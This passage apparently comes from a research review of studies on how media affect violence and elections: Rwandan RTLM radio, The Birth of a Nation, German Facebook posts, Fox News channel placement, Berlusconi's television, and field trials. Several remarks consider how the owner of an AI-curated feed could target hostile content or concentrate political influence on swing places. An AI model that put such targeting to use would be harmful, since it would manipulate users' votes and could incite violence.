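As with births, steering changes only the content, here α. A service owner who replaced calm videos with violent ones should therefore expect the laboratory result, a slight rise in violence if it changes at all. To get the reduction in violence found with cinema films, the service would have to draw people away from riskier evenings, but people can scroll through videos on a phone in a bar. Dahl and DellaVigna did find similar results for rented videos, so the reduction does not seem to depend on being in a cinema.

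Other popular entertainment can increase violence. Dahl and DellaVigna cite one study in which domestic violence rose when the local American football team unexpectedly lost, and another in which college football games raised crime in the host town, plausibly because spectators drink.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government led the killing of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hard-liners had founded the year before, encouraged the killers. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, told Hutus they must kill or be killed, and made clear that nobody would punish them for taking part.

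In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in radio reception across Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station RTLM caused. RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital, and a village could receive the station while its neighbour behind a ridge could not. He calculated the signal strength for every 90-metre square of land, and from that how much of each of 1,065 villages had reception. The station's founders probably chose the transmitter sites to reach sympathetic Hutus, so he compared only villages in the same commune (a local district) and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to block the signal.

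He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village after the genocide. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by other civilians. Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, made no difference, so the effect seems to have come from what RTLM broadcast. Prosecutions might also reflect how willing each village was to accuse people, but in a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages that had received RTLM had lost more children, mainly sons.

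A village's participation in militia violence also rose by 48% when the share of its neighbours within 10 km who could receive the station rose by one standard deviation, or 18 percentage points. Reception farther away had no detectable effect.

Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated that about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of the total, would not have taken part without RTLM. About 22,000 of them were in the militia category. He attributes 16,000 of these to spillover from nearby villages and 6,000 to direct exposure. He found no spillover in the violence of other civilians, so across all perpetrators the direct effect was about twice as large as the spillover.

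Coordination could explain the difference between the two groups. Joining an armed group is safer when many others join, so each recruit makes the next easier to persuade. A group that forms in one village can also travel to another, and killers interviewed after the genocide described militia reinforcements arriving by vehicle to lead larger attacks. Militia violence rose little where radio reception was patchy and rose sharply where most of a village could listen, though the margins of error are wide.

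### Objections to the Rwanda estimate

Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at work, and many farmed hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then told people what he had heard.

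This objection could mean the estimate is too low. If people in badly covered villages heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups of villages were more alike than the map indicates, and comparing them would understate the station's influence. The estimate would be too high only if the map's errors were related to something else that caused violence. Danning suggests one possibility, that the terrain also influenced where families chose to live.

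Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict which of two villages had more violence, using villages left out when fitting the model. The model picked correctly 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. This casts some doubt on the effect of reception but doesn't refute it, because most of the differences between villages have causes that the model misses, and an influence responsible for a tenth of the violence could easily go undetected among them. He also cites a study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that found no link between reception and killing across whole communes. Comparing whole communes discards the differences between neighbouring villages, which are the most convincing part of the original design.

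The more important objection is that the station operated amid an organised campaign. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them face to face. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Straus's main claim is that radio mattered only within a wider context of violence, and Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that this is compatible with a measurable effect in villages with better reception.

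Both can be right, because Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the effect of a station joining a campaign that already had a government, weapons and militias. RTLM sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims and read out the number plates of people trying to escape. It also threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutus. Without an organised campaign behind them, the same broadcasts would probably have caused much less violence, and most of the spillover would not have happened.

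### *The Birth of a Nation* and the Ku Klux Klan

RTLM's founders used their station to promote killing, whereas the American director D. W. Griffith denied wanting to inflame racial tension with his 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation*. The three-hour film portrayed Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that had dissolved in the 1870s, as heroes. About 10 million people, a fifth of white American adults, saw it in its first two years.

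Because the film needed an orchestra and special equipment, companies toured it for almost five years, reaching 621 counties. Ang, in *The Birth of a Nation* (2023), compared these counties, before and after the film arrived, with other counties in the same state. The weekly chance of a lynching, on average 0.03%, rose by 0.11 percentage points in the month after the film arrived, which Ang calls a roughly fourfold increase.

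This result rests on very few events, since only 15 of the counties that showed the film had a lynching or race riot in the following year. By standard tests, a change this large would occur about 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% for riots if the film had no effect. Ang found stronger evidence for lynchings by assigning the film random arrival dates 500 times. Only two of those trials produced as large a rise. *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold more tickets, had no similar effect.

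William Simmons founded a new Klan six months after the premiere of *The Birth of a Nation*. Of the counties that showed the film, 56% had a Klan chapter at some point by 1930, compared with 25% of the others. Because distributors chose wealthier and more urban places, Ang compared counties by whether they already had a cinema in 1914, and estimated that the film raised the chance of a chapter by 66 percentage points. Early cinemas did not predict Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, and neither did cinemas that opened after 1918 in other states.

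These checks support the direction of the effect more than its size. The 66-point estimate is about twice the raw gap, a difference Ang attributes partly to screenings missing from his data. His estimate for counties with low religious membership is 101 points, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

In *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”*, Robert Kaestner (2023), who had also challenged the *16 and Pregnant* estimate, calls Ang's analysis ill-conceived. He says that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise from 1919 and its collapse after 1925. Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, noted that it had received the final text too late to invite Ang to reply in the same issue.

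The timing suggests that the film was not enough by itself to make the Klan grow. Membership stagnated until the film's tour ended, then grew quickly after the Klan set up a recruiting department in June 1920. But the film did give Simmons an audience and symbols. He put recruiting advertisements next to its showtimes in Atlanta and marched his followers to the premiere. The new Klan also took white robes and burning crosses from the film, neither of which had been standard practice in the original group.

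Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciliation Narratives* that the film also made public language more patriotic and less divisive, increased military enlistment and brought former enemies in the Civil War closer together culturally. Ang found no change in how counties voted. He also found that counties that had shown the film had about 1.2 more hate crimes a year per 100,000 people from 2000 to 2018, but many other differences between the counties could have contributed to that over the century.

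### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents over 111 weeks, including 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party with more than 420,000 followers, and located the page's active users in 4,466 municipalities. When posts about refugees surged, attacks increased more in places with more of these users.

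Hostile people might be more likely both to follow the AfD and to react violently to the same news, whether or not they saw it on Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when people lost access. Facebook had major outages in nine of the 111 weeks, and hundreds of internet failures cut off single municipalities. During both kinds of outage, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. Local internet failures reduced attacks only through their effect on social media use, so it is unlikely that potential attackers were busy fixing their connections.

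The pattern also held when Facebook use was measured by the number of Nutella fans instead of AfD supporters. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks was weaker in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

The study claims that Facebook helped to spread hostility and turn it into attacks, not that Facebook created the hostility. Some of the data are sparse, with an average of only three active AfD page users per 10,000 residents and about one incident in 150 weeks in a typical municipality. The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how many attacks it caused across the country.

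Violence also leads people to post, so any simple comparison of the two is misleading. *Triggered* (2026) estimated how active online groups would have been if particular violent events had not happened. On the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, 9 of 36 events had a clear effect. The largest followed a shooting in Oakland in May 2020, when the number of people posting rose by 41%, though George Floyd's murder four days earlier may have inflated this figure. Studying the German Facebook outages avoids most of this problem, because attacks on refugees don't cause outages.

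An outage removes both the content and the time spent on Facebook, but Germany's NetzDG law targeted only the content. It threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously illegal posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Because the platforms stayed online, this suggests that the reduction came from the change in content rather than from people spending their time differently.

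### What decides the direction and size of the effect

Whether entertainment raises or lowers violence depends first on what it replaces. A film that keeps young men out of bars can reduce assaults even if its content makes them slightly more aggressive. Once people are watching, the content matters more, and its effect depends heavily on who they are. Danning cites a study finding that Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one. He also cites research showing that broadband increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism.

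This makes an average effect a poor guide to what a personalized feed could do. A radio station broadcasts to everybody, including people its message repels, but a recommender can send hostile videos only to people who linger on them, even if its owner knows nothing about their politics. The owner could also use this ability to find people at risk of becoming violent and keep them occupied with something else.

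Content can also signal what other people will tolerate. RTLM made it clear that killers would face no punishment, and Ang suggests that packed screenings may have shown racists how many people shared their views. Signals of disapproval might have the opposite effect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) studies such signals, but it concerns hate online. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on an Indian video app covered in a later section, also measures online behaviour. Neither result can be converted into a number of assaults, because most people who post or share hateful material never attack anyone.

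The largest effects seem to require coordination, in which people act because they expect others to join them. Social media can help with this, and Müller and Schwarz cite evidence that it increased protest in Russia by making protests easier to organise. But personalization may also make coordination harder. A cinema audience in 1915 could see each other cheering, whereas people watching separate feeds don't know who else has seen the same video. To coordinate them, a service would need something they knew they shared, such as a group, a live event or a visible count of supporters. It would also need people willing to organise the violence offline, as the militias did in Rwanda.

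## Votes: studies of partisan news and entertainment channels

People can vote without the organisers a mob needs, and officials publish the vote totals for each town. Economists have compared these totals with the spread of several television channels, most often Fox News, Rupert Murdoch's conservative American cable channel.

### Fox News arrives, one cable company at a time

*The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. A fifth of them had Fox News on cable by the November 2000 election, and whether a town had it depended heavily on when the local cable company had signed a deal. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

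Between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the vote rose by about 3.5 percentage points. It rose slightly less in towns with Fox News than in the others, but the towns with Fox News were more than twice as large, and larger towns may have been moving away from the Republicans for other reasons. After adjusting for each town's population and cable system, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel added 0.4 points to the Republican share when they compared towns in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points when they compared towns in the same county.

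Because the effect appears only after adjustment, it needs other support, and two checks provide some. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not shifted unusually between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel could have affected votes. Towns that got it between 2000 and 2003 did not shift unusually in 2000. However, an earlier draft, which weighted all towns equally and included about 550 with doubtful data, found no effect. Weighting towns by size and dropping those with doubtful data were sensible changes, but the economists made them after seeing the first result.

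Their list of towns also contained errors. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Yurukoglu checked it against better records and found that nearly 40% of the places listed as lacking Fox News on cable had it. Correcting the errors lowered the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, although mistakes of this kind usually hide part of an effect, so the estimate should have risen.

When few people watch a channel, even a small change in votes implies that it persuaded a sizeable share of them. The estimated share depends on who counts as a viewer. In a survey, about 17% of Americans said they had watched Fox News in the past week, but only 3.5% of people who kept a viewing diary recorded a full half-hour. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that the channel persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if viewers are counted from the survey, and 11 to 28% if they are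 counted from the diaries. Jun and Lee reanalysed the data and concluded that the effect was fairly large among people who watched because their cable company carried the channel, but that they could infer little about anyone else.

Some of the extra Republican votes probably came from people who would not otherwise have voted, since turnout rose most in Democratic districts. A survey of 22,592 people by Hopkins and Ladd, summarised in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), is consistent with this. It found that Fox News had no effect across the whole sample but raised intended Republican votes by 2.6 points among Republicans and independents.

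Fox News also seems to have changed people's general leanings more than their opinions of particular candidates. Republicans gained 0.7 points in Senate races, which the channel rarely covered. In the two months before the election, two of its talk shows mentioned Hillary Clinton and her opponent in New York 99 times, and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. But the Republican gain in New York was not measurably larger than elsewhere.

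### Channel numbers as an accident

By 2004 almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used differences in its channel number. People flicking through channels tend to start from a low number, so they are more likely to stop at Fox News if it is channel 25 than if it is channel 65. Cable companies had mostly assigned these numbers hurriedly in the mid-1990s, when many new channels arrived at once, and seldom changed them afterwards.

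Fox News's channel number on cable did not depend on how Republican an area had been in 1996, and it did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox News. Satellite subscribers saw the same channel list nationwide. If cable companies had given Fox News low numbers where people already liked it, satellite viewers there should have watched more of it too.

Giving Fox News a channel number one standard deviation lower, and so nearer the start of the list, increased viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week and raised the Republican vote share in 2008 by 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, an extra hour a week would raise a viewer's chance of voting Republican by about 7 points, though the plausible range runs from almost zero to about 15. The economists found no clear effect for MSNBC, a smaller rival that had moved to the left only around 2006.

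Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, applied the same method to elections from 1998 to 2020. The same improvement in channel position had little effect on the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 and 2004. It added 0.37 points in 2008, which could be chance, then about 0.5 in 2012 and 0.6 in both 2016 and 2020. By the end of the period, Republicans were gaining similar amounts in Senate and governor's races, and somewhat more in House races. In surveys of about 661,000 people, the share who called themselves Republicans also rose by about 0.75 points. The researchers had viewing figures for only four of the years, so for most elections they could measure the effect of channel position but not of viewing time.

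This growth helps to distinguish between two theories of persuasion that DellaVigna and Kaplan set out in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*. If viewers are rational, the effect of a slanted channel should fade as they recognise the slant and discount what they hear. If they discount too little, the effect should last. Fox News's slant was well known by 2004, yet its effect was still growing a decade later. Some of that growth came from a larger audience, but the channel would not have moved viewers who fully discounted its slant.

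Fox News may also have influenced people who never watched it, through their local newspapers. According to *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022), the slant of local newspapers changed several years after the channel arrived in their area.

### What removing Fox News would have done

The estimates above compare a little more Fox News with a little less. To work out the effect of the whole channel, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which each person has a position on a left–right scale and moves towards the channels they watch. For somebody who watches one channel, leaving out random changes of mind, the new position after a year is

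r′ = (r + ρTc) / (1 + ρT)

Here r is the viewer's old position, c is the channel's position, T is the hours watched per week, and ρ (rho) is the strength of the influence. The economists estimated ρ at 0.052, so watching an hour a week for a year moves a viewer about 5% of the way to the channel's position. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, so ten hours a week would move them about 34% of the way rather than 50%.

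They then simulated elections in which no cable system carried Fox News. They also compared the slant that helps Republicans most with the slant that helps Democrats most, to work out how far an owner could swing the vote. The table gives both results in percentage points of the national vote.

| Election | Republican loss without Fox News | Largest swing available to Fox News | Largest swing available to one owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC |
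|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 21.2 |
| 2008 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 28.9 |

The share of the vote that Republicans would have lost without Fox News grew mainly because the channel's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008. The channel also moved to the right, and its influence built up from one election to the next.

The first row agrees fairly well with the studies of the channel's arrival, but the later rows need more caution. The natural experiment changed viewing by 2.5 minutes a week, while average viewing of Fox News was about 60 minutes a week, so the 6.3 points extrapolate the measured effect over a range more than twenty times as wide. The model also contains only three news channels, so no other conservative outlet can replace Fox News when it is removed. It also doesn't let viewers become disgusted with a channel and move away from its position,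 although some laboratory research suggests that they do.

The last column has the same weaknesses and others. Martin and Yurukoglu call it a worst case, in which the owner cares only about votes. It also measures the distance between two extremes, so an owner starting in the middle could move the vote by only part of that distance. The comparison between channels is probably more reliable than the totals. CNN could have swung the vote more than Fox News in each of these elections (by 18.6 points in 2008), because it had a large audience with mixed politics. Most entertainment services fit that description better than a partisan news channel does.

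### The slant that wins votes and the slant that wins viewers

In the model, an owner who wants influence faces a trade-off. A channel far from a viewer's own position influences that viewer more, but the viewer is less likely to watch it. As an invented example, suppose a balanced channel has 10 million viewers and changes no votes. With a mild slant it keeps 9 million viewers and persuades 1% of them, which is 90,000 votes. With a strong slant it keeps 7 million and persuades 2%, or 140,000. With an extreme slant it keeps only 4 million and persuades 3%, or 120,000. The strong slant changes the most votes, even though the balanced channel has the most viewers. Moving from the strong slant to the extreme one loses both viewers and votes.

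Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that all three channels would have attracted the most viewers with a slant close to the centre. They also estimated that CNN was far from the slant that would have won the most votes for the Democrats, while Fox News was close to the one that would have won the most for the Republicans, and by 2008 had gone slightly past it. A more centrist Fox News would have gained about 5 minutes of viewing per person a week in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, when it had about 60. By that estimate, its politics reduced its audience by more than a third in 2008.

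The calculation shows how much influence an owner could gain by accepting a smaller audience, but it does not prove that Murdoch gave up money for influence. Advertisers pay more for some viewers than for others, and Fox News earns most of its income from cable companies' fees, which are probably higher for a channel unlike its rivals. The calculation also assumes that the other two channels would have kept the same political slant.

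A television channel faces this trade-off because it shows every viewer the same slant. An AI-curated entertainment system can vary the slant from user to user, so it should lose fewer people for the same influence. It would also depend less on users seeking out its politics. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed people's taste for like-minded news from their simulation, viewers of every kind watched Fox News and the whole electorate moved to the right. With that taste included, the electorate split into two camps. A feed that people open for comedy or football is closer to the simulation without that taste. However, this is an inference from a model in which viewers never react against the slant, and real users might notice the politics and resent it.

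### Primaries, and the host of *The Apprentice*

The trade-off matters less when the contest is inside one party. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, studied the Tea Party, an insurgent movement that pushed the Republican Party to the right in 2009 and 2010. Using channel numbers again, they found that exposure to Fox News raised donations to Tea Party candidates and their share of the vote in Republican primaries, but did not raise donations to other Republicans. The effect came mostly from committed Republicans, who would have voted Republican in November anyway, so studies of the general election would miss this effect.

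Li and Martin's explanation is that primary voters cannot use the party label to choose between candidates and often know little about them. The channel had more influence on easy actions than on demanding ones. In April 2009 it made no noticeable difference to attendance at Tea Party rallies, though its coverage did not yet clearly favour the movement.

Entertainment may work the same way. Donald Trump hosted the reality show *The Apprentice* for years before he ran for president. Kim and Patterson argue in *The American Viewer* that the show helped viewers feel they knew him. They estimated its effect on votes using people's tendency to stay on the channel they are already watching. According to the summary in *How Entertainment Media Shapes Electoral Behavior*, the show raised Trump's vote share in the 2016 Republican primaries, with no sign of an effect in the general election.

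Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *From apprentice to president?*, also found no effect of *The Apprentice* in the general election. Counties where more people had watched it voted more heavily Republican in 2016, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how those counties had voted before and how much they watched NBC, which broadcast the show. So the show may have helped Trump win the nomination, when voters had many Republicans to choose from, but it probably did not move votes between the parties.

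### Berlusconi's channels before Berlusconi's party

The clearest evidence on entertainment comes from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi built a television network before he became prime minister. Only the state could broadcast television there until 1976. Berlusconi started a channel in 1980 and bought two rivals between 1982 and 1984, forming the network now called Mediaset. It showed cartoons, soap operas, quiz shows, films and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news and educational programmes.

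Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used the network's uneven early expansion as a natural experiment. Its 1,710 transmitters gave a good signal to about half of the population in 1985, and it reached 98% by 1990, so some towns had several more years of light entertainment than others. They calculated the signal strength in each of about 8,100 municipalities, and what it would have been without mountains in the way. As in the Rwandan radio study, they used the difference made by the terrain and compared places within the same small area.

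Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993 and won the election three months later. A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the party's 1994 vote share by 0.85 percentage points. Comparing pairs of neighbouring towns, one with good reception and one without, gave an estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 points. After the same adjustments, signal strength did not predict how towns had voted from 1976 to 1992, but it was still associated with higher incomes and more schooling, so the economists adjusted for those as well.

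Berlusconi is very unlikely to have placed the transmitters to win votes. He had taken over most of them from local stations, and by his own account he did not think of entering politics until 1992 or 1993.

The effect was similar in the next four elections, at 0.7 points in 1996, 0.8 in 2001, 0.9 in 2006 and 1.0 in 2008. By 2008 every town had received the network for at least 18 years, and the difference came from a few extra years of access in the early 1980s. In 2013 the effect on Forza Italia's vote disappeared, but towns with early access gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo.

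In surveys of about 10,600 voters, early access raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. The age groups in between showed no significant effect. Children watched the most television, at 3.3 hours a day in 1983, compared with 2.6 hours for adults aged 25 to 44. The survey estimates look too high, because the two affected groups made up about a fifth of voters and would together have added 1.6 to 2 points to the party's share, about twice the gain in the actual results.

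Durante and his colleagues propose a different mechanism for each group. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when they introduced news in 1991. These viewers were 16.6 percentage points more likely than other people their age to get their news mainly from Mediaset, which favoured its owner. This part of the effect is ordinary partisan persuasion of an audience that entertainment had attracted.

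The suggested explanation for the children is that light entertainment replaced reading and activities with other people. As adults, those with early access scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy and 0.2 standard deviations lower in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to an association. Berlusconi and Grillo both used simple language, and both their parties did better among less educated voters. The test scores come from a survey of 4,598 adults of all ages, so the margins of error are wide and the literacy result could be due to chance. The explanation also depends on several steps, from cartoons to test scores to votes, and is plausible but unproven.

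If the mechanism is right, displacement changed the children's votes without anyone steering them. Berlusconi benefited for 15 years because his style suited the voters his channels had helped to form, and then a rival with a similar style benefited instead. An owner who fills people's time with light entertainment could change how they vote without choosing the direction, and might not keep their votes.

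### Russia, where one channel was the exception

Fox News entered a market that already had many channels. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's data, its effect on votes was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller for every ten extra channels on a town's cable system, perhaps because viewers heard other views or because they watched less Fox News.

Russia was close to the opposite case before the parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion*, by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011), compared areas with and without NTV's signal. It estimated that NTV cut the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

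The fall in the government party's vote is more than ten times the Fox News effect in 2000. Viewers without NTV heard mainly the government's side. The government party was also only a few months old, so few people had settled opinions about it and, as in American primaries, the lack of a familiar label left more room for persuasion. Voters in an established two-party system usually have firmer loyalties, and most of them can find other sources, so the Russian figure is better treated as an upper limit for such countries than as a forecast.

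### Why a fraction of a point can decide an election

Fox News was available to only about a third of Americans in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that it shifted the national vote by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 votes. But George W. Bush became president because he won Florida, by an official margin of 537 votes. If the channel had its average effect there, it shifted about 10,757 votes. The corrected data suggest an effect half as large, which would still be ten times the margin.

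When voters switch parties, one side loses the votes that the other gains, so a shift of 0.6 points in vote share changes the winning margin by 1.2 points. Ash and colleagues point out that Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, which decided the 2016 election, by 0.7 points, and that Joe Biden won Wisconsin, which decided the 2020 election, by 0.6. Moving Fox News a few positions in the cable lineup could have changed either result.

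Electoral rules can magnify a shift in the same way. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia's vote share in 1994 would have been about 1.5 percentage points lower. They calculate that its coalition would then have won 18 fewer of the 463 single-member seats the two main coalitions contested in 1994, and 61 fewer seats in 1996.

Many other things, including the weather, could also have decided elections this close, and nobody can know years ahead which contests will be close. An owner with a small but reliable effect on votes would therefore only occasionally change who wins. Unlike the owner of a television channel, the owner of a feed can wait for the polls, then concentrate on users in the few places where half a percentage point would matter.

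## Trials that assigned programmes and advertisements at random

When Globo or Fox News reached a town, people got a new medium and its message together, and natural experiments can rarely separate the effects of the two. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports a trial in rural Burkina Faso that separated them by randomizing both. The trial covered 16 local radio stations whose broadcasts barely overlapped, and a random half of them ran a family planning campaign for two and a half years. Around all 16 stations, the researchers also selected women whose households had no radio and offered radios to a random half of them.

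### Contraception on the radio in Burkina Faso

The villages had fewer than 1,500 people each and no mains electricity, so radio was almost the only mass medium. The non-profit Development Media International (DMI) made the campaign. Each station broadcast ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in shows a week, using stories in which characters had to make a difficult decision. The campaign took up 4% of all airtime, but 17% of airtime in the hours when most people listened.

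By the end of the trial, 29.5% of women in areas without the campaign were using modern contraception, such as implants, injections or pills, and the figure was 5.1 percentage points higher in campaign areas. Clinic records, which don't depend on what women tell interviewers, show that health centres in campaign areas also handed out 11% more injectable contraceptives. About 89.5% of women in campaign areas often listened to the radio, and 70.5% would not have used modern contraception without the campaign. The persuasion rate, meaning the share of listeners persuaded among those who would not otherwise have used it, is therefore 0.051 / (0.895 × 0.705), or 8.1%. Glennerster and colleagues compare this with 11.6% for Fox News, though estimates for that channel vary widely with the definition of a viewer.

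Being offered a free radio raised contraceptive use by 5.3 points in areas where the campaign was on air and lowered it by 4.6 points in areas where it was not. These are intention-to-treat effects, and DMI delivered radios to only 72% of the women, so the effects on those who received one were probably larger.

The stations without the campaign had no agenda against contraception, and all 16 had agreed to run the campaign if chosen. But about a sixth of their peak airtime went to debates and call-in shows, where callers often condemned family planning and hosts felt unprepared to contradict them. Glennerster and colleagues suggest that hearing the local majority's views pressured women to conform. The drop was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who at the start wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception. The radios did not change how many children women wanted.

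This explanation is a conjecture, but it also fits Brazil. Globo's novelas showed poor rural women a world in which small families were normal, while Burkina Faso's call-in shows exposed women to neighbours who had large ones. If media pull people towards whatever seems normal on air, an owner can choose the direction of the effect by choosing who is on air.

The evidence on births is weaker. In the year before the final survey, 15.9% of women in campaign areas gave birth, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers had not listed births in advance as an outcome because they expected too few to detect a change. They project that a national campaign would lead to 10,000 fewer births a year among 3.8 million women. That is about 0.3 percentage points, less than a fifth of the gap in the survey.

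One of the three researchers, Joanna Murray, works for DMI, although she did not handle the data directly.

### Dramas about HIV and reconciliation

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. For *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera invited about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in urban Nigeria to screenings of either *Shuga* or an unrelated series. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were twice as likely to have been tested for it, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. A doubling may still be a small change in the population if few people would otherwise have been tested.

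The economists also tested whether the drama worked by informing viewers or by making them want to fit in. They told some viewers what their peers believed and let some bring friends, but neither made a detectable difference. They concluded that the drama worked mainly by informing viewers.

A radio drama in Rwanda had the opposite pattern ten years after the genocide. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), made by LaBenevolencija, used two fictional communities to stand for Hutus and Tutsis because censors would not have allowed direct references to ethnicity. In the story, a quarrel over land turns violent, and a boy and girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) studied 40 adults in each of 12 communities. Once a month for a year, assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, about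 16 hours in all. Half the groups heard *Musekeweya*, and the others heard a soap opera about health and AIDS.

The drama's lessons about violence and trauma had almost no effect on what listeners believed. Listeners were no more likely than the other groups to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, which the programme had tried to teach. But their views on how people should behave changed. For someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of *Musekeweya* would have lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

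Paluck tested this at a farewell party, where her team gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes and let the group decide how to share them. Most groups that had heard the health drama accepted the first suggestion, which was to hand the stereo to a local official. The six health-drama groups voiced one dissenting opinion and made one comment about the group's ability to cooperate, compared with seven of each in the six reconciliation groups.

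Twelve conversations are not much evidence, and arguing over a stereo is very different from refusing to join a massacre. Everyone also listened in a group and reacted aloud, so Paluck could not separate the effect of the drama from the effect of hearing neighbours approve of it. Someone watching alone on a phone would not hear those reactions.

### Campaign contact and political advertisements

Most political trials have found much smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier American experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements with nine new ones. Its best guess was that contact within two months of a general election won over one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate was one in 175, or about 0.6 percentage points.

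For the new experiments, the researchers worked with Working America, which sends canvassers to people's homes. Half of the voters who opened the door got a political conversation and the other half got a conversation about something else, so the researchers could compare people who had been reached. On average, even the in-person political conversations had no effect on how people voted in the general election.

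There were exceptions:

- Campaigns did win votes in primaries and in ballot measures (direct votes on a policy), where candidates or policies carry no party label.
- Contact months before a general election moved people by about 3 points if researchers asked them straight afterwards, once one unusually noisy study was left out. The effect had faded by election day.
- Working America sometimes found persuadable voters by running experiments early in the campaign and then concentrating on the kinds of people who had responded. In one state, according to Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

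The last exception matters most for AI-curated entertainment, because the system can run such experiments all day at almost no cost. However, Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could identify these voters only in some elections.

There was less evidence on television and online advertising, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, added a good deal to it. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed 49 real advertisements to 34,000 people, while a control group saw a car insurance advertisement. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The margin of error for voting intentions was about 1.4 points either way, so the true effect on them could be zero.

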